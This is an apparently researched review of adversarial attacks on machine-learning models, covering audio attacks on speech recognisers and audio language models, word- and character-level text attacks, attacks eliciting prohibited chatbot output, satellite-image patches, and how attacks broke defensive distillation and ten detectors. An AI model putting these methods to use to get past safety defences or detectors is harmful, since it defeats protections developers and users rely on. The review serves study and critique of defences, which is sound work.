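Ultrasonic commands leave physical traces that a defender can look for. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes EarArray, which detected 99 per cent of inaudible commands by checking how quickly the sound fades, since ultrasound fades faster than audible sound. An attacker may find this check harder to evade than one based on a learned pattern, but a detection rate on known attacks doesn't measure how hard it is to evade.

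The SoK argues, without testing this experimentally, that adversarial training is a poor defence for voice assistants. It can reduce accuracy on normal speech, and it may not help against signal-processing attacks, whose features resemble those of real commands. In the 2020 study of speaker recognition, adversarial training with projected gradient descent was the best of the defences tested.

Compression seemed a promising defence because it discards details that people don't hear, where an attacker might hide a change. Carlini and Wagner got past MP3 compression in 2018 by using louder changes. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) instead alters the compact code that a neural compression system uses to represent sound. Compression preserves that code, so the change survives. The paper concludes that compression is better understood as a weakness to attack than as a defence.

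### Current recognisers and speech-language models

OpenAI's Whisper was trained on a very large collection of recordings and copes well with everyday noise, but *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) cites several studies showing that it is still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Raina and colleagues found in 2024 that a short universal sound can make Whisper stop transcribing, so attackers no longer need a separate change for each recording. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong, 2025) reports that on smaller versions of Whisper, an attacker can make this sound less audible while keeping most of its effect.

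The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also goes beyond added noise, using voice conversion to change how a voice sounds while keeping the words. An adversarially trained recogniser may have learned to resist small changes to the waveform but not changes like these.

Language models that accept speech have an audio encoder, which turns sound into a form that the language model can use. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes an untargeted attack on the encoder F alone:

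maximise ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂  with every value of δ between −ε and ε

This is faster than computing gradients through the whole language model. The attacker adds the noise to a user's command so that the model fails to recognise it. Carlini and Wagner had considered untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting because a misspelled word rarely helps an attacker, but blocking a command can do real harm.

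The paper measures success by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number in the reference transcript. That rate doesn't always reflect the harm. Turning "turn off the alarm" into "turn on the alarm" gives an error rate of only 25 per cent but reverses the command.

*SARSteer* (2025) proposes a defence that steers such models towards refusing harmful requests. On the model Qwen2-Audio, it reduced the success rate of projected gradient descent from 24.4 to 6 per cent. But without the defence, random noise succeeded 27.2 per cent of the time. The noise was stronger than the changes allowed to projected gradient descent. Even so, an optimised attack should normally do much better than noise, so the attack was probably a weak test of the defence.

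The researchers also converted the prompts from two text attacks into speech and tried 50 from each on another model, Kimi-Audio. The defence reduced one attack's success rate from 58 to 10 per cent and the other's from 14 to 6 per cent. *SARSteer* calls these attacks adaptive, but the experiment mainly tests whether existing text attacks still work when spoken.

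## How did the attacks carry over to text?

Spammers were altering text long before anyone altered a photograph to fool a neural network, but the methods developed for images need major changes to work on text. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) give three reasons in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. First, text is discrete. A language network turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers, but a small step along it usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Second, people notice a changed letter or word but miss a small change to a pixel. Third, a small edit can change what a sentence means, in which case the classifier's new answer may be correct.

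The last problem is the hardest, because nobody has an agreed distance for meaning. Suppose an attacker may replace one word in the film review "this was a good movie":

| Measure | "good" becomes "great" | "good" becomes "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 1 | 1 |
| Letters inserted, deleted or replaced | 4 | 3 |
| Distinct words in common | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

By all three measures, "bad" is at least as close to "good" as "great" is. Researchers therefore often compare embeddings instead, using the cosine of the angle between them:

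cos(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

A value near 1 means that the two words tend to appear in similar contexts. Opposites also tend to appear in similar contexts, so some attacks use embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. The researcher still has to set a minimum similarity, and the results depend heavily on it.

### Adding a sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided the problem by leaving the original text unchanged. To test systems that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph, they added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled an answer to the question but wasn't one. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", picked "Central Park" as a fake answer, and combined the altered question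 and fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

Across 16 systems, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because the attack used whichever of up to five versions of each sentence produced the worst answer. A fairer comparison uses one version chosen at random. People then scored 89.2 and the systems averaged about 47, so the systems still lost far more than people did.

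Jia and Liang also tried adding ten words of nonsense, chosen by repeatedly querying the system. The average score of the four systems they tested this way fell to 6.7.

The reading systems treated two sentences with different meanings as the same. Jia and Liang call this fault overstability and contrast it with the oversensitivity of image classifiers, which treat two nearly identical pictures as different. A defence that makes a model ignore small changes could make overstability worse.

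### Changing letters

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients on text without landing between letters. Their target read text one character at a time, with each character represented by a list of zeros and a single 1 that marks its place in the alphabet. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1, and the gradient gives an estimate of the effect:

change in loss ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

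One gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible replacement. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible replacements, which the attacker would otherwise have to test one by one. HotFlip then searches for a few changes that work well together.

HotFlip was tested on a classifier that sorted news articles into four topics. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a world-news story as science and technology with 95 per cent confidence. The attack succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time against an ordinary classifier and 69.3 per cent after adversarial training, which also slightly reduced errors on unaltered articles. Human readers classified the altered articles almost as accurately as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.7 per cent compared with 87.5 per cent.

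Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only changes that produced a string outside the vocabulary, to avoid turning one real word into another. This protects the meaning, but a spelling checker could therefore catch most of the changes.

They also tried replacing whole words, on a classifier of film reviews. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word and have a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. With one or two replacements per review, they could fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2 per cent of those it had classified correctly.

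### Replacing words

Two years later, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, reported far higher success with an attack called TextFooler. Their attacker sees the classifier's scores but not its parameters. Take a made-up review, "The acting is superb and the story moves quickly", which a classifier rates as positive with a score of 0.90. The attack works like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and see how far the score falls. Suppose it falls to 0.60 without "superb", 0.72 without "quickly" and 0.86 without "acting". The attack starts with "superb" and never replaces common words such as "the".
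2. Collect up to 50 words with similar embeddings. Suppose these include "terrific", "lavish" and "superbly".
3. Remove any that are a different part of speech, such as "superbly". Then use another network to compare the meaning of each new sentence with the original, and remove those below a threshold. Suppose this removes "lavish".
4. Try what is left on the classifier. "Terrific" lowers the score to 0.70, so the attack keeps it and moves on to "quickly". "Promptly" gives 0.55 and "hastily" gives 0.41, which makes the review negative, and the attack stops.

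If several replacements change the label, the attack uses the one that best preserves the meaning. But "the story moves hastily" sounds like a criticism, so a less favourable label is partly justified. The filter in step 3 is supposed to prevent this, but the paper describes it in two ways. In the text, the filter compares each new sentence with the original. In the pseudocode, it compares the sentence with the latest altered version, which would let several small shifts in meaning add up.

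Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a widely used language model from Google. Its accuracy on single-sentence film reviews fell from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent, with about one word in six changed. On longer reviews, it fell from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent with 6.1 per cent of words changed. The altered reviews did not transfer well to other models, which still correctly classified between 75 and 90 per cent of the long reviews that had fooled the first model.

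Jin and colleagues also asked people to check 100 altered film reviews. People gave the altered and original versions the same label 92 per cent of the time, and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1 on average. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, label agreement was only 85 per cent. The researchers explain that a reasonable-looking replacement can change the correct label there. For example, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" doesn't.

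### Do the altered sentences mean the same?

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) suspected that much of this success came from weak filters. They proposed four constraints that an attack may have to meet, depending on its purpose: the altered text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, differ from the original by few characters, and not make readers suspect that anyone changed it.

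Morris and colleagues also changed the question put to human judges. People may call two sentences "similar" because most of the words match, so the judges instead rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an earlier attack called GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. In one change that counted as a success for TextFooler, a film described as a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". In half of TextFooler's altered texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. Judges could tell real from altered sentences 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

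Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. They used human ratings to choose new thresholds, 0.9 for the similarity of words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added the grammar checker. Against BERT, the attack's success rate collapsed:

| Task | Original filters | Stricter filters | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 |
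| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 |
| The same, from more varied sources (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 |

Most of the fall in the success rate came from the threshold for individual words. Without it, the rate rose again to between 53 and 87 per cent, while removing the grammar checker made almost no difference. This helps explain why HotFlip, with its fairly strict threshold of 0.8, had found so few examples.

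The low rates don't prove that BERT is safe. A strict filter also rejects some replacements that a person would accept, and a better search might find others. Not every altered text passed, either. The average rating for Yelp reviews was 3.94, just below the pass mark of 4, and even a higher average can include bad examples. The safest conclusion is that TextFooler's original success rates are a poor guide to how often BERT misclassifies a faithful paraphrase.

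The same experiment reversed the ranking reported by Jin and colleagues, who had found that TextFooler beat GeneticAttack. With the same filters applied to both, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often on single-sentence film reviews, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries. Its success rate was 95.0 per cent against TextFooler's 91.1 with the loose filters, and 12.0 against 10.6 with the strict ones.

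Even people find it hard to fool a text classifier by replacing words while preserving the meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people tried this. When they had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural, they fooled the classifier 49 per cent of the time. Other people judged that only 58 per cent of the successful examples had kept their sentiment.

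Newer language models can suggest more natural replacements. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), human judges and GPT-4 both preferred examples from such a model to TextFooler's more than half the time. But a natural example can differ in meaning from the original text, so this preference doesn't show that the original label is still correct.

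### The text surveys

Zhang and colleagues classify attacks in five ways: by application, goal, type of network, unit of text changed and the attacker's access to the model. They organise most of their discussion by access, as many image surveys do. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, Huq and Pervin (2020) organise theirs by unit of text, with classes for characters, words, sentences and combinations.

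The second scheme is easier for a newcomer, but its classes overlap. Huq and Pervin count a word altered to look like a typing mistake as a word-level change, although the attacker alters characters to produce it. They put HotFlip in the combined class because it can change both characters and words. Neither scheme separates attacks by whether they preserve meaning, so each can group word-level attacks whose filters differ too much for their success rates to be comparable. The constraints that Morris and colleagues proposed are more useful for comparing such attacks.

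Both surveys recognise the problem. Zhang and colleagues say few of the attacks they reviewed try to keep the correct answer unchanged. They accept noticeable changes only in work meant to make models more robust. Huq and Pervin complain that researchers test on different datasets and have no benchmark or standard toolbox. Such a toolbox, TextAttack, was already in development, and Morris and colleagues used it for their 2020 comparison.

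The surveys also make mistakes about the work they describe:

- Zhang and colleagues write that Jia and Liang added meaningless paragraphs chosen by hand. In fact, a program wrote the main set of sentences, and people corrected them so that they made sense.
- Huq and Pervin say that both of Jia and Liang's main attacks ran on 16 systems, but the nonsense attack ran on only four. They also write that nobody has introduced universal perturbations for text, after describing a 2019 attack by Wallace and colleagues that does exactly this.
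- They disagree about who came first. Zhang and colleagues name Jia and Liang in 2017 as the first to attack neural networks for text, while Huq and Pervin name Papernot and colleagues in 2016. The earlier paper did attack such networks, though Huq and Pervin note that its random replacements preserved neither meaning nor grammar.

Two vision surveys had copied a mistake about the constant in Szegedy and colleagues' search, and Zhang and colleagues' survey also repeats it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* reports Jia and Liang's main result correctly but treats F1 as accuracy, which hides the partial credit that F1 gives to partly correct answers.

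Defences receive less attention in these two surveys. Huq and Pervin describe one that corrects misspelled words before the classifier sees them, and another that gives all the synonyms of a word the same code, so that swapping them changes nothing. The second presumably discards some useful information, such as the difference between "good" and "superb" in a film review. Huq and Pervin found no defence that handled every type of attack.

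*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) is more optimistic, and credits the growing number of defences with "substantially improving the robustness" of existing models. Experiments with adversarial training give this view mixed support. HotFlip still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time after such training. Jin and colleagues found that adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent, but Morris and colleagues found no significant improvement when they trained on TextFooler's examples or on their own stricter ones. If the original labels no longer fit many of the examples, training on those examples also teaches the model some wrong answers.

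### From wrong labels to prohibited output

The surveys up to 2022 mostly concern models whose output can be checked against a correct answer, such as a label, a translation or a passage that answers a question. As chatbots spread, surveys turned to attacks that make language models produce text their developers had prohibited. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) is an early example. It explains language models to security researchers and adversarial attacks to language researchers, and it also covers models that take images and systems in which several models work together. It organises the subject by these kinds of system, whereas the older surveys organised it by the attacker's access to the model or by the unit of text.

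The change affects the definition of an attack. An adversarial example in the usual sense has to stay close to an original input and get a wrong label. For prohibited output, the condition is closer to this:

f(x) is in P

Here f(x) is the model's reply to the input x, and P is the set of outputs that the developer prohibits. The attacker can write the whole input, so they may have no original to stay close to and no reader to deceive. Morris and colleagues had already described a similar case, in which people who share an illegal PDF know that someone has altered it and don't mind. There is also no single correct answer. Developers define P differently and can change it, so the same reply may count as a successful attack on one model and as normal behaviour from another.

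Researchers now have to judge the model's output, as they do when they attack vision-language models with altered pictures, but they no longer have to show that the input kept its meaning. Lenient judging raises the success rate, much as TextFooler's loose filters did.

The older definition still applies when a language model classifies text, for example to filter spam or abusive comments, because the altered message must still make sense to a reader.

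## What changed with satellite and aerial images?

Remote sensing means observing the Earth's surface from a distance, usually from a satellite or an aircraft. People use the images to map crops, follow the growth of cities and assess damage after disasters. Satellites collect too many images for people to examine one by one, so neural networks do much of the analysis. Most of these networks and the attacks on them came from ordinary computer vision.

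The data come in several forms:

- **Optical images** record red, green and blue light, like a photograph.
- **Multispectral images** have a few more bands, often including near-infrared light, which healthy plants reflect strongly.
- **Hyperspectral images** have a hundred or more narrow bands, enough to separate materials that look the same colour to a person.
- **Radar images** record the echoes of microwaves that the sensor sends out, so they also work at night and through cloud.

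### The attacker's problem

*Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who changes something on the ground to fool a classifier of satellite images. A single image can be 11 kilometres across, so nobody can make a faint change to the whole scene. The attacker can alter only a few spots, which may cover very few pixels, because at a resolution of 30 metres each pixel covers 900 square metres.

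Extra bands restrict the attacker further. Green paint may match grass in visible light but reflect much less near-infrared. Czaja and colleagues suggest using models of how materials mix within a pixel to work out which changes are possible. In the simplest such model, a pixel's values are a weighted average:

pixel = a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … ,  with every aᵢ ≥ 0 and all of them adding up to 1

Here mᵢ is the list of material i's values, one for each band, and aᵢ is the share of the pixel it covers. If a tarpaulin covers a tenth of the pixel, every band moves a tenth of the way towards the tarpaulin's value. The attacker chooses the material and the area, but can't adjust each band separately.

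The change also has to keep working each time the satellite returns, every few days, when the crops, shadows, haze and clouds may be different. But satellites usually photograph the ground from almost directly overhead and from a known height, so the attacker has fewer angles and distances to plan for than someone attacking a phone camera.

An attacker who prefers to alter the image file needs access to it somewhere between the sensor and the classifier. Few outsiders have that.

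### A patch 50 metres wide

Czaja and colleagues simulated a physical attack on a classifier trained on Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images with 63 kinds of building and land use. They chose 66 places with at least eight usable images each, and placed a square, opaque patch in the middle of every scene. The patch r had to produce a chosen label ℓ in several images of the same place:

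minimise  J(x₁ ⊕ r₁, ℓ) + … + J(xₘ ⊕ rₘ, ℓ) + λ · penalty

J is the classifier's loss, xᵢ is the i-th image, rᵢ is the patch scaled to that image's resolution, and ⊕ means "covered by". The penalty discourages patches that stand out from the ground or don't follow strong edges such as roof lines. The method is close to the one behind the 3D-printed turtle, but it uses real images from different dates instead of simulated views.

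| Patch size | Success when designed on one image | Success when designed on four images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 metres | 11.9% | 31.3% |
| 40 × 40 metres | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| 50 × 50 metres | 19.2% | 53.1% |

The researchers describe measuring success over the whole sequence of images, which would include those used to design the patch. In a sequence of eight, a patch that worked only on those images would score 12.5 per cent if it was designed from one image and 50 per cent if it was designed from four. The results are fairly close to these figures, so it is unclear how well a patch would work on the satellite's next pass. One patch made the classifier label a helipad as an office building, but failed on a very similar image of the same helipad.

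The largest patch would also cover about a third of a football pitch, so it might cause some errors simply by hiding what is underneath. The study doesn't report a test with a plain patch of the same size. The researchers also left out images with heavy cloud, a low sun or a steep viewing angle. They reasonably called the analysis preliminary.

### Scene classification and the first benchmark

Most of the early work that followed was on scene classification, in which a network gives a whole aerial image one label, such as "harbour" or "forest". *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* (2019) reports that images are easier to attack when their class resembles another in the features the network uses. Researchers then moved on to other sensors. *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) describes attacks by Chen and colleagues on classifiers of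 optical and radar scenes, and by Xu, Du and Zhang on hyperspectral ones.

Xu, Du and Zhang also published a study of scene classification in 2021. They found that examples made on AlexNet fooled AlexNet, but ResNet and DenseNet, two newer designs, largely resisted them. Xu and Ghamisi wanted examples that would fool many networks at once. They call these "universal", although each image gets its own change, unlike with the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

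Their method relies on the early layers of different networks responding to similar simple patterns:

1. Average ten images from different classes into one blurred mixture.
2. Feed the mixture and the target image x into a surrogate network, and record the features from an early layer.
3. Change x so that its features move towards the mixture's, while also raising the ordinary loss for the correct label y.
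4. Repeat, carrying over part of the direction from earlier steps.

The attack maximises

L = L_mix(x) + β · L_ce(x, y)

L_mix is higher when the two sets of features are more alike, L_ce is the ordinary loss, and β is only 0.0005. The team made adversarial examples on ResNet18 and tested them on Inception-v3, using the UCM collection of aerial photographs. The ordinary loss alone gave a success rate of 31.7 per cent. Adding L_mix raised it to 64.6 per cent, and carrying over the direction raised it to 70.9 per cent.

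These rates include images that the network already got wrong without an attack, which makes weak attacks look more effective than they are. On AID, a larger collection, the fast gradient sign method had a success rate of 22.5 per cent against AlexNet, but AlexNet already got 10.3 per cent of the clean images wrong. Xu and Ghamisi also give the perturbation budget as 1 without making the scale clear, so their results are hard to compare with those of other papers.

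The UAE-RS benchmark is a published set of altered satellite and aerial images. The altered images for classification were made using ResNet18. The 15 other networks tested scored 90 to 98 per cent on clean UCM images and 17 to 41 per cent on the altered ones. On AID, their accuracy fell from 88–96 per cent to 6–23 per cent.

Xu and Ghamisi conclude that deeper networks generally resist the attack better, but their table gives little support for this. AlexNet, the shallowest of the 16 networks, resisted it better than 12 of the others on both image collections, UCM and AID. Among three versions of DenseNet, the deeper ones did better on UCM but slightly worse on AID. A network's similarity to ResNet18 may matter more than its depth.

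The benchmark also covers segmentation, with just five large images from each of two cities. The mean F1 score of a network called DeepLab-v3+ fell from 84.4 to 14.6 on images of Vaihingen in Germany, but only from 82.5 to 62.6 on images of Zurich. These results differ so much that an average over both cities would not be very informative.

UAE-RS is a convenient first test for a defence, but its images are fixed, so it can't replace an adaptive attack.

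### Two surveys and a ranking

The first broad overviews for satellite and aerial images came roughly five years after those for computer vision. One by Xu, Ghamisi and others, on AI security for geoscience and remote sensing, appeared in a journal in 2023. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) write in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* that this overview discusses challenges and future trends but does not study the robustness of particular methods. In their table of 21 earlier surveys, they mark two as covering remote sensing and three as touching on it.

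Mei and colleagues combined a survey with experiments. They tested scene classifiers on AID and object detectors on DOTA, a collection of aerial images with labelled objects. The classifiers included ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers, and the detectors included YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Swin Transformer. The team ran attacks with full access to the models and also tested the effects of fog, rain, snow and several kinds of random noise.

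The classifiers' ranking depended heavily on the attack. Two vision transformers came first and second against Carlini and Wagner's attack, but neither made the top five against ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy was below 0.05 per cent, too low to rank the classifiers. A high rank under the other attacks is therefore little evidence that a classifier is safe to use.

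Attacks on the detectors used adversarial patches, including one design tested both on the target and next to it. A patch for a parked aircraft, for example, could go on the wing or on the ground beside the aircraft. Placing it on the ground may suit an attacker who needs to keep using the aircraft.

| Test | Best detector | Place of YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | YOLOv5 | 1st |
| Fog, rain and snow | YOLOv5 | 1st |
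| Patch on the target | Cascade R-CNN | 3rd |
| Patch outside the target | Faster R-CNN | Below 5th |

A detector that outperforms others in bad weather can thus lose that advantage when someone places an adversarial patch. This is the benchmark's most useful finding, because a buyer might reasonably have taken the weather results to indicate general robustness. However, the benchmark alters existing datasets, so it doesn't test whether a patch would still work after being painted, weathered and photographed from the air.

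Research on physical attacks has continued. Waseda University's list for August 2026 includes ColorFD, a black-box physical attack on remote-sensing detectors, and ARMOR, a method for training robust aerial detectors with little data.

### Attacks on before-and-after pairs

Change detection compares two images of the same place taken at different times. In 2025, Hao, Dang and Li published physical attacks on systems that detect new or demolished buildings, using patches in the later image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) studied a harder task, in which the model must also identify the type of land before and after the change.

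They attacked six models on four datasets with ten steps of PGD, changing no pixel value by more than 2 out of 255. The main score counts a changed pixel as correct only if its land type is also correct. Averaged over the datasets, the models' scores on this measure fell from 61.5–76.0 to 8.0–11.3. Their scores for finding the changed areas fell by only 23 to 32 per cent. A map could therefore mark roughly the right places as changed while getting the type of nearly all the changes wrong, for example labelling a new housing estate as a new lake.

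The two images also affect each other's results. When the researchers altered only the earlier image, the score for the later date fell by 30 to 59 per cent. A defender who checks only new images could miss an altered one in the archive.

Random noise reduced the main score by at most 0.05 per cent, but comparing it with the attack is a little unfair because the noise was typically about a quarter as strong as the largest change the attack could make.

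In Yu and colleagues' tests, attacks made on one model reduced another's score by only 4.4 per cent on average. The largest reduction was 26.6 per cent, between two models with the same type of encoder. In Xu and Ghamisi's results, by contrast, even an ordinary iterative attack made on ResNet18 fooled other AID classifiers 48 to 76 per cent of the time. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in task, measure of success and probably budget. Yu and colleagues did not try methods designed to improve transfer, and they warn against treating their low figure as evidence of security.

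### How much of this was new?

Researchers first showed that known attacks worked on satellite and aerial images, then tried other sensors and tasks, and then produced a benchmark and surveys, which is a common sequence when a method reaches a new domain. Many of these papers claim to be the first of their kind. The 2019 paper on image recognition claims to discuss the problem in remote sensing "for the first time", but Czaja and colleagues had done so a year earlier. The group of researchers is also small. Xu and Ghamisi wrote the benchmark, helped write the survey of AI security, and wrote the 2026 study with a third author.

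Much of the work used only three bands, the same number as an ordinary colour photograph. Functional Map of the World offers images with up to eight bands, but Czaja and colleagues used only red, green and blue. Xu and Ghamisi dropped one of the four bands in the Zurich images, and all four datasets in the 2026 study have three bands. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether extra bands make an attack harder. The hyperspectral work is an exception, but changing a spectrum in a file doesn't show that any real material could produce the altered spectrum.

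The work on time and physical scale added more. Models for satellite and aerial images can compare pictures of the same place taken at different times, so an attack on one image can affect the results for the other. Ordinary image classifiers don't usually work with such pairs. Specifying a patch's size in metres also makes it obvious when an attack is impractical.

The digital attacks have a less convincing threat model. In one of the 2026 study's datasets, each image covers about 156 square kilometres, so an attacker could not slightly brighten or darken all of it from the ground and would have to alter the file. Someone with that access could often replace a new image with an old one of the same place, which would hide a new building and require no gradients. Small changes make more sense if a person also inspects the images, or if other copies exist for comparison.

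Physical patches are more plausible, because whoever wants to hide something often controls the land around it. But that attacker has a specific aim, while the 2026 attack tried to cause as many errors as possible. On its most detailed dataset, it hid only 2 to 19 per cent of the changed pixels that the models had found before the attack. Yu and colleagues list targeted attacks and the physical effects of taking an image among the things they did not test.

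## What happens after a defence is published?

The paper introducing a new defence usually reports high accuracy against existing attacks. Other researchers then design an attack for that defence, and the defence's accuracy falls, often to zero. They publish advice on better testing, but later defences fail in similar ways. More than ten years after the first defences, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a "persistent cycle" of this sort.

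Biggio and Roli distinguish reactive from proactive arms races in computer security. In a reactive arms race, an attacker studies a working system and finds a way past it, then the designer studies the attack and adds a countermeasure. For example, spammers added random noise to their images to defeat text extraction, and filter designers responded with classifiers that learned from simple visual features. Image spam has since declined, but spammers have kept finding other ways to evade filters.

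In a proactive arms race, the designer works through a cycle before deploying the system: list the likely threats, simulate the attacks, add countermeasures where needed, and repeat.

Research on defences has been mostly reactive. Researchers publish a defence and learn what was wrong with it only after someone, usually another academic, breaks it. Most advice on evaluation asks researchers to be proactive and attack their own defence before they publish it.

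### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one gives, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The effect came from a setting called the temperature. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits z into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / ( exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T) )

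The defender trains both networks at a high temperature T, such as 100, and sets T back to 1 when the second network goes into use. During training, the network learns logits about 100 times larger to offset the division by T, and they stay that large when T returns to 1. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the combined size of the logits on handwritten digits and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

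If a two-class network outputs logits of 2 and 0, the class probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent. Multiplying both logits by 100 reduces the smaller probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. But the multiplication doesn't change which logit is larger, so the boundary between the classes doesn't move.

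Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient, and slightly changed how an existing attack chose which pixels to alter. Against a distilled network, the original attack had succeeded on 0.45 per cent of digits. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent, changing about 36 of the 784 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time and needed 45 pixels. They admit the comparison is a little unfair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

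### The Carlini-Wagner attack

A month later, the same two researchers published a more general attack that many later papers adopted as a standard test. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for an image x′ close to x that the network would give a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max( largest other logit − logit of t, −κ )

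The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the network towards the wrong label. Suppose the logits are 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and the attacker wants "dog". The second term starts at 2 and falls as the gap between the logits closes. If κ is 0, it stops falling once the logits are equal, and the rest of the search can go towards making the change smaller. If κ is 4, the attack continues until "dog" leads by 4. The network is then more confident in its mistake, and the altered image is more likely to fool other networks.

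Because ℓ uses the logits, it avoids the rounding that had stopped earlier attacks on distilled networks. The attack also replaces each pixel value with ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, so every pixel stays within the valid range of 0 to 1. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack looks for the smallest c that still works. The smallest value is the correct choice here, unlike in Szegedy and colleagues' formula, because c multiplies the penalty for failure.

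Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the second term. They write that cross-entropy, the loss most earlier attacks had used, did worst. Their results don't quite support this, since cross-entropy succeeded every time while three of the others often failed.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" tested versions of its attack for the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances, and all three succeeded on every image tried on distilled networks. The paper describes the L2 attack as performing only slightly worse than on ordinary networks. The average L2 distance between the original and altered images rose from 1.76 to 2.2 for digits. For CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, which is more than a slight increase, but a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only about 3 of 255 steps.

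Dividing the logits by T should also have made the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, but distillation still resisted it, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Ten detectors

By 2017, several groups had turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods from the first seven papers on detection. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained detector.

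Some detectors did badly even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One examined activity inside the network and caught 99 per cent of adversarial examples made with simple attacks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the best version trained caught 81 per cent but also rejected 28 per cent of ordinary pictures.

Another detection method, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, relied on a real statistical difference between clean and altered digits that came from the MNIST dataset itself. MNIST digits are centred, so the pixels round the edge are almost always zero, and most attacks change them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. An attacker could presumably avoid detection on MNIST by leaving the border unchanged.

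The attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten. For a detector that is a separate network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier by adding an extra class, "adversarial", with this score:

(D(x) + 1) · (largest logit of the classifier)

An attacker can merge the classifier and its detector D into one network by adding an "adversarial" class, whose score is the largest logit multiplied by 1 + D(x). D(x) is positive when the detector flags an image as adversarial and negative when it doesn't. If the largest logit is 10, a D(x) of 0.2 gives the extra class a score of 12, so the system rejects the image, while a D(x) of −0.2 gives it a score of 8, so the image passes. The attacker can then run an ordinary attack on the merged network, targeting any wrong label except "adversarial". On one such detector for digits, this attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 per cent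 larger than those needed without the detector.

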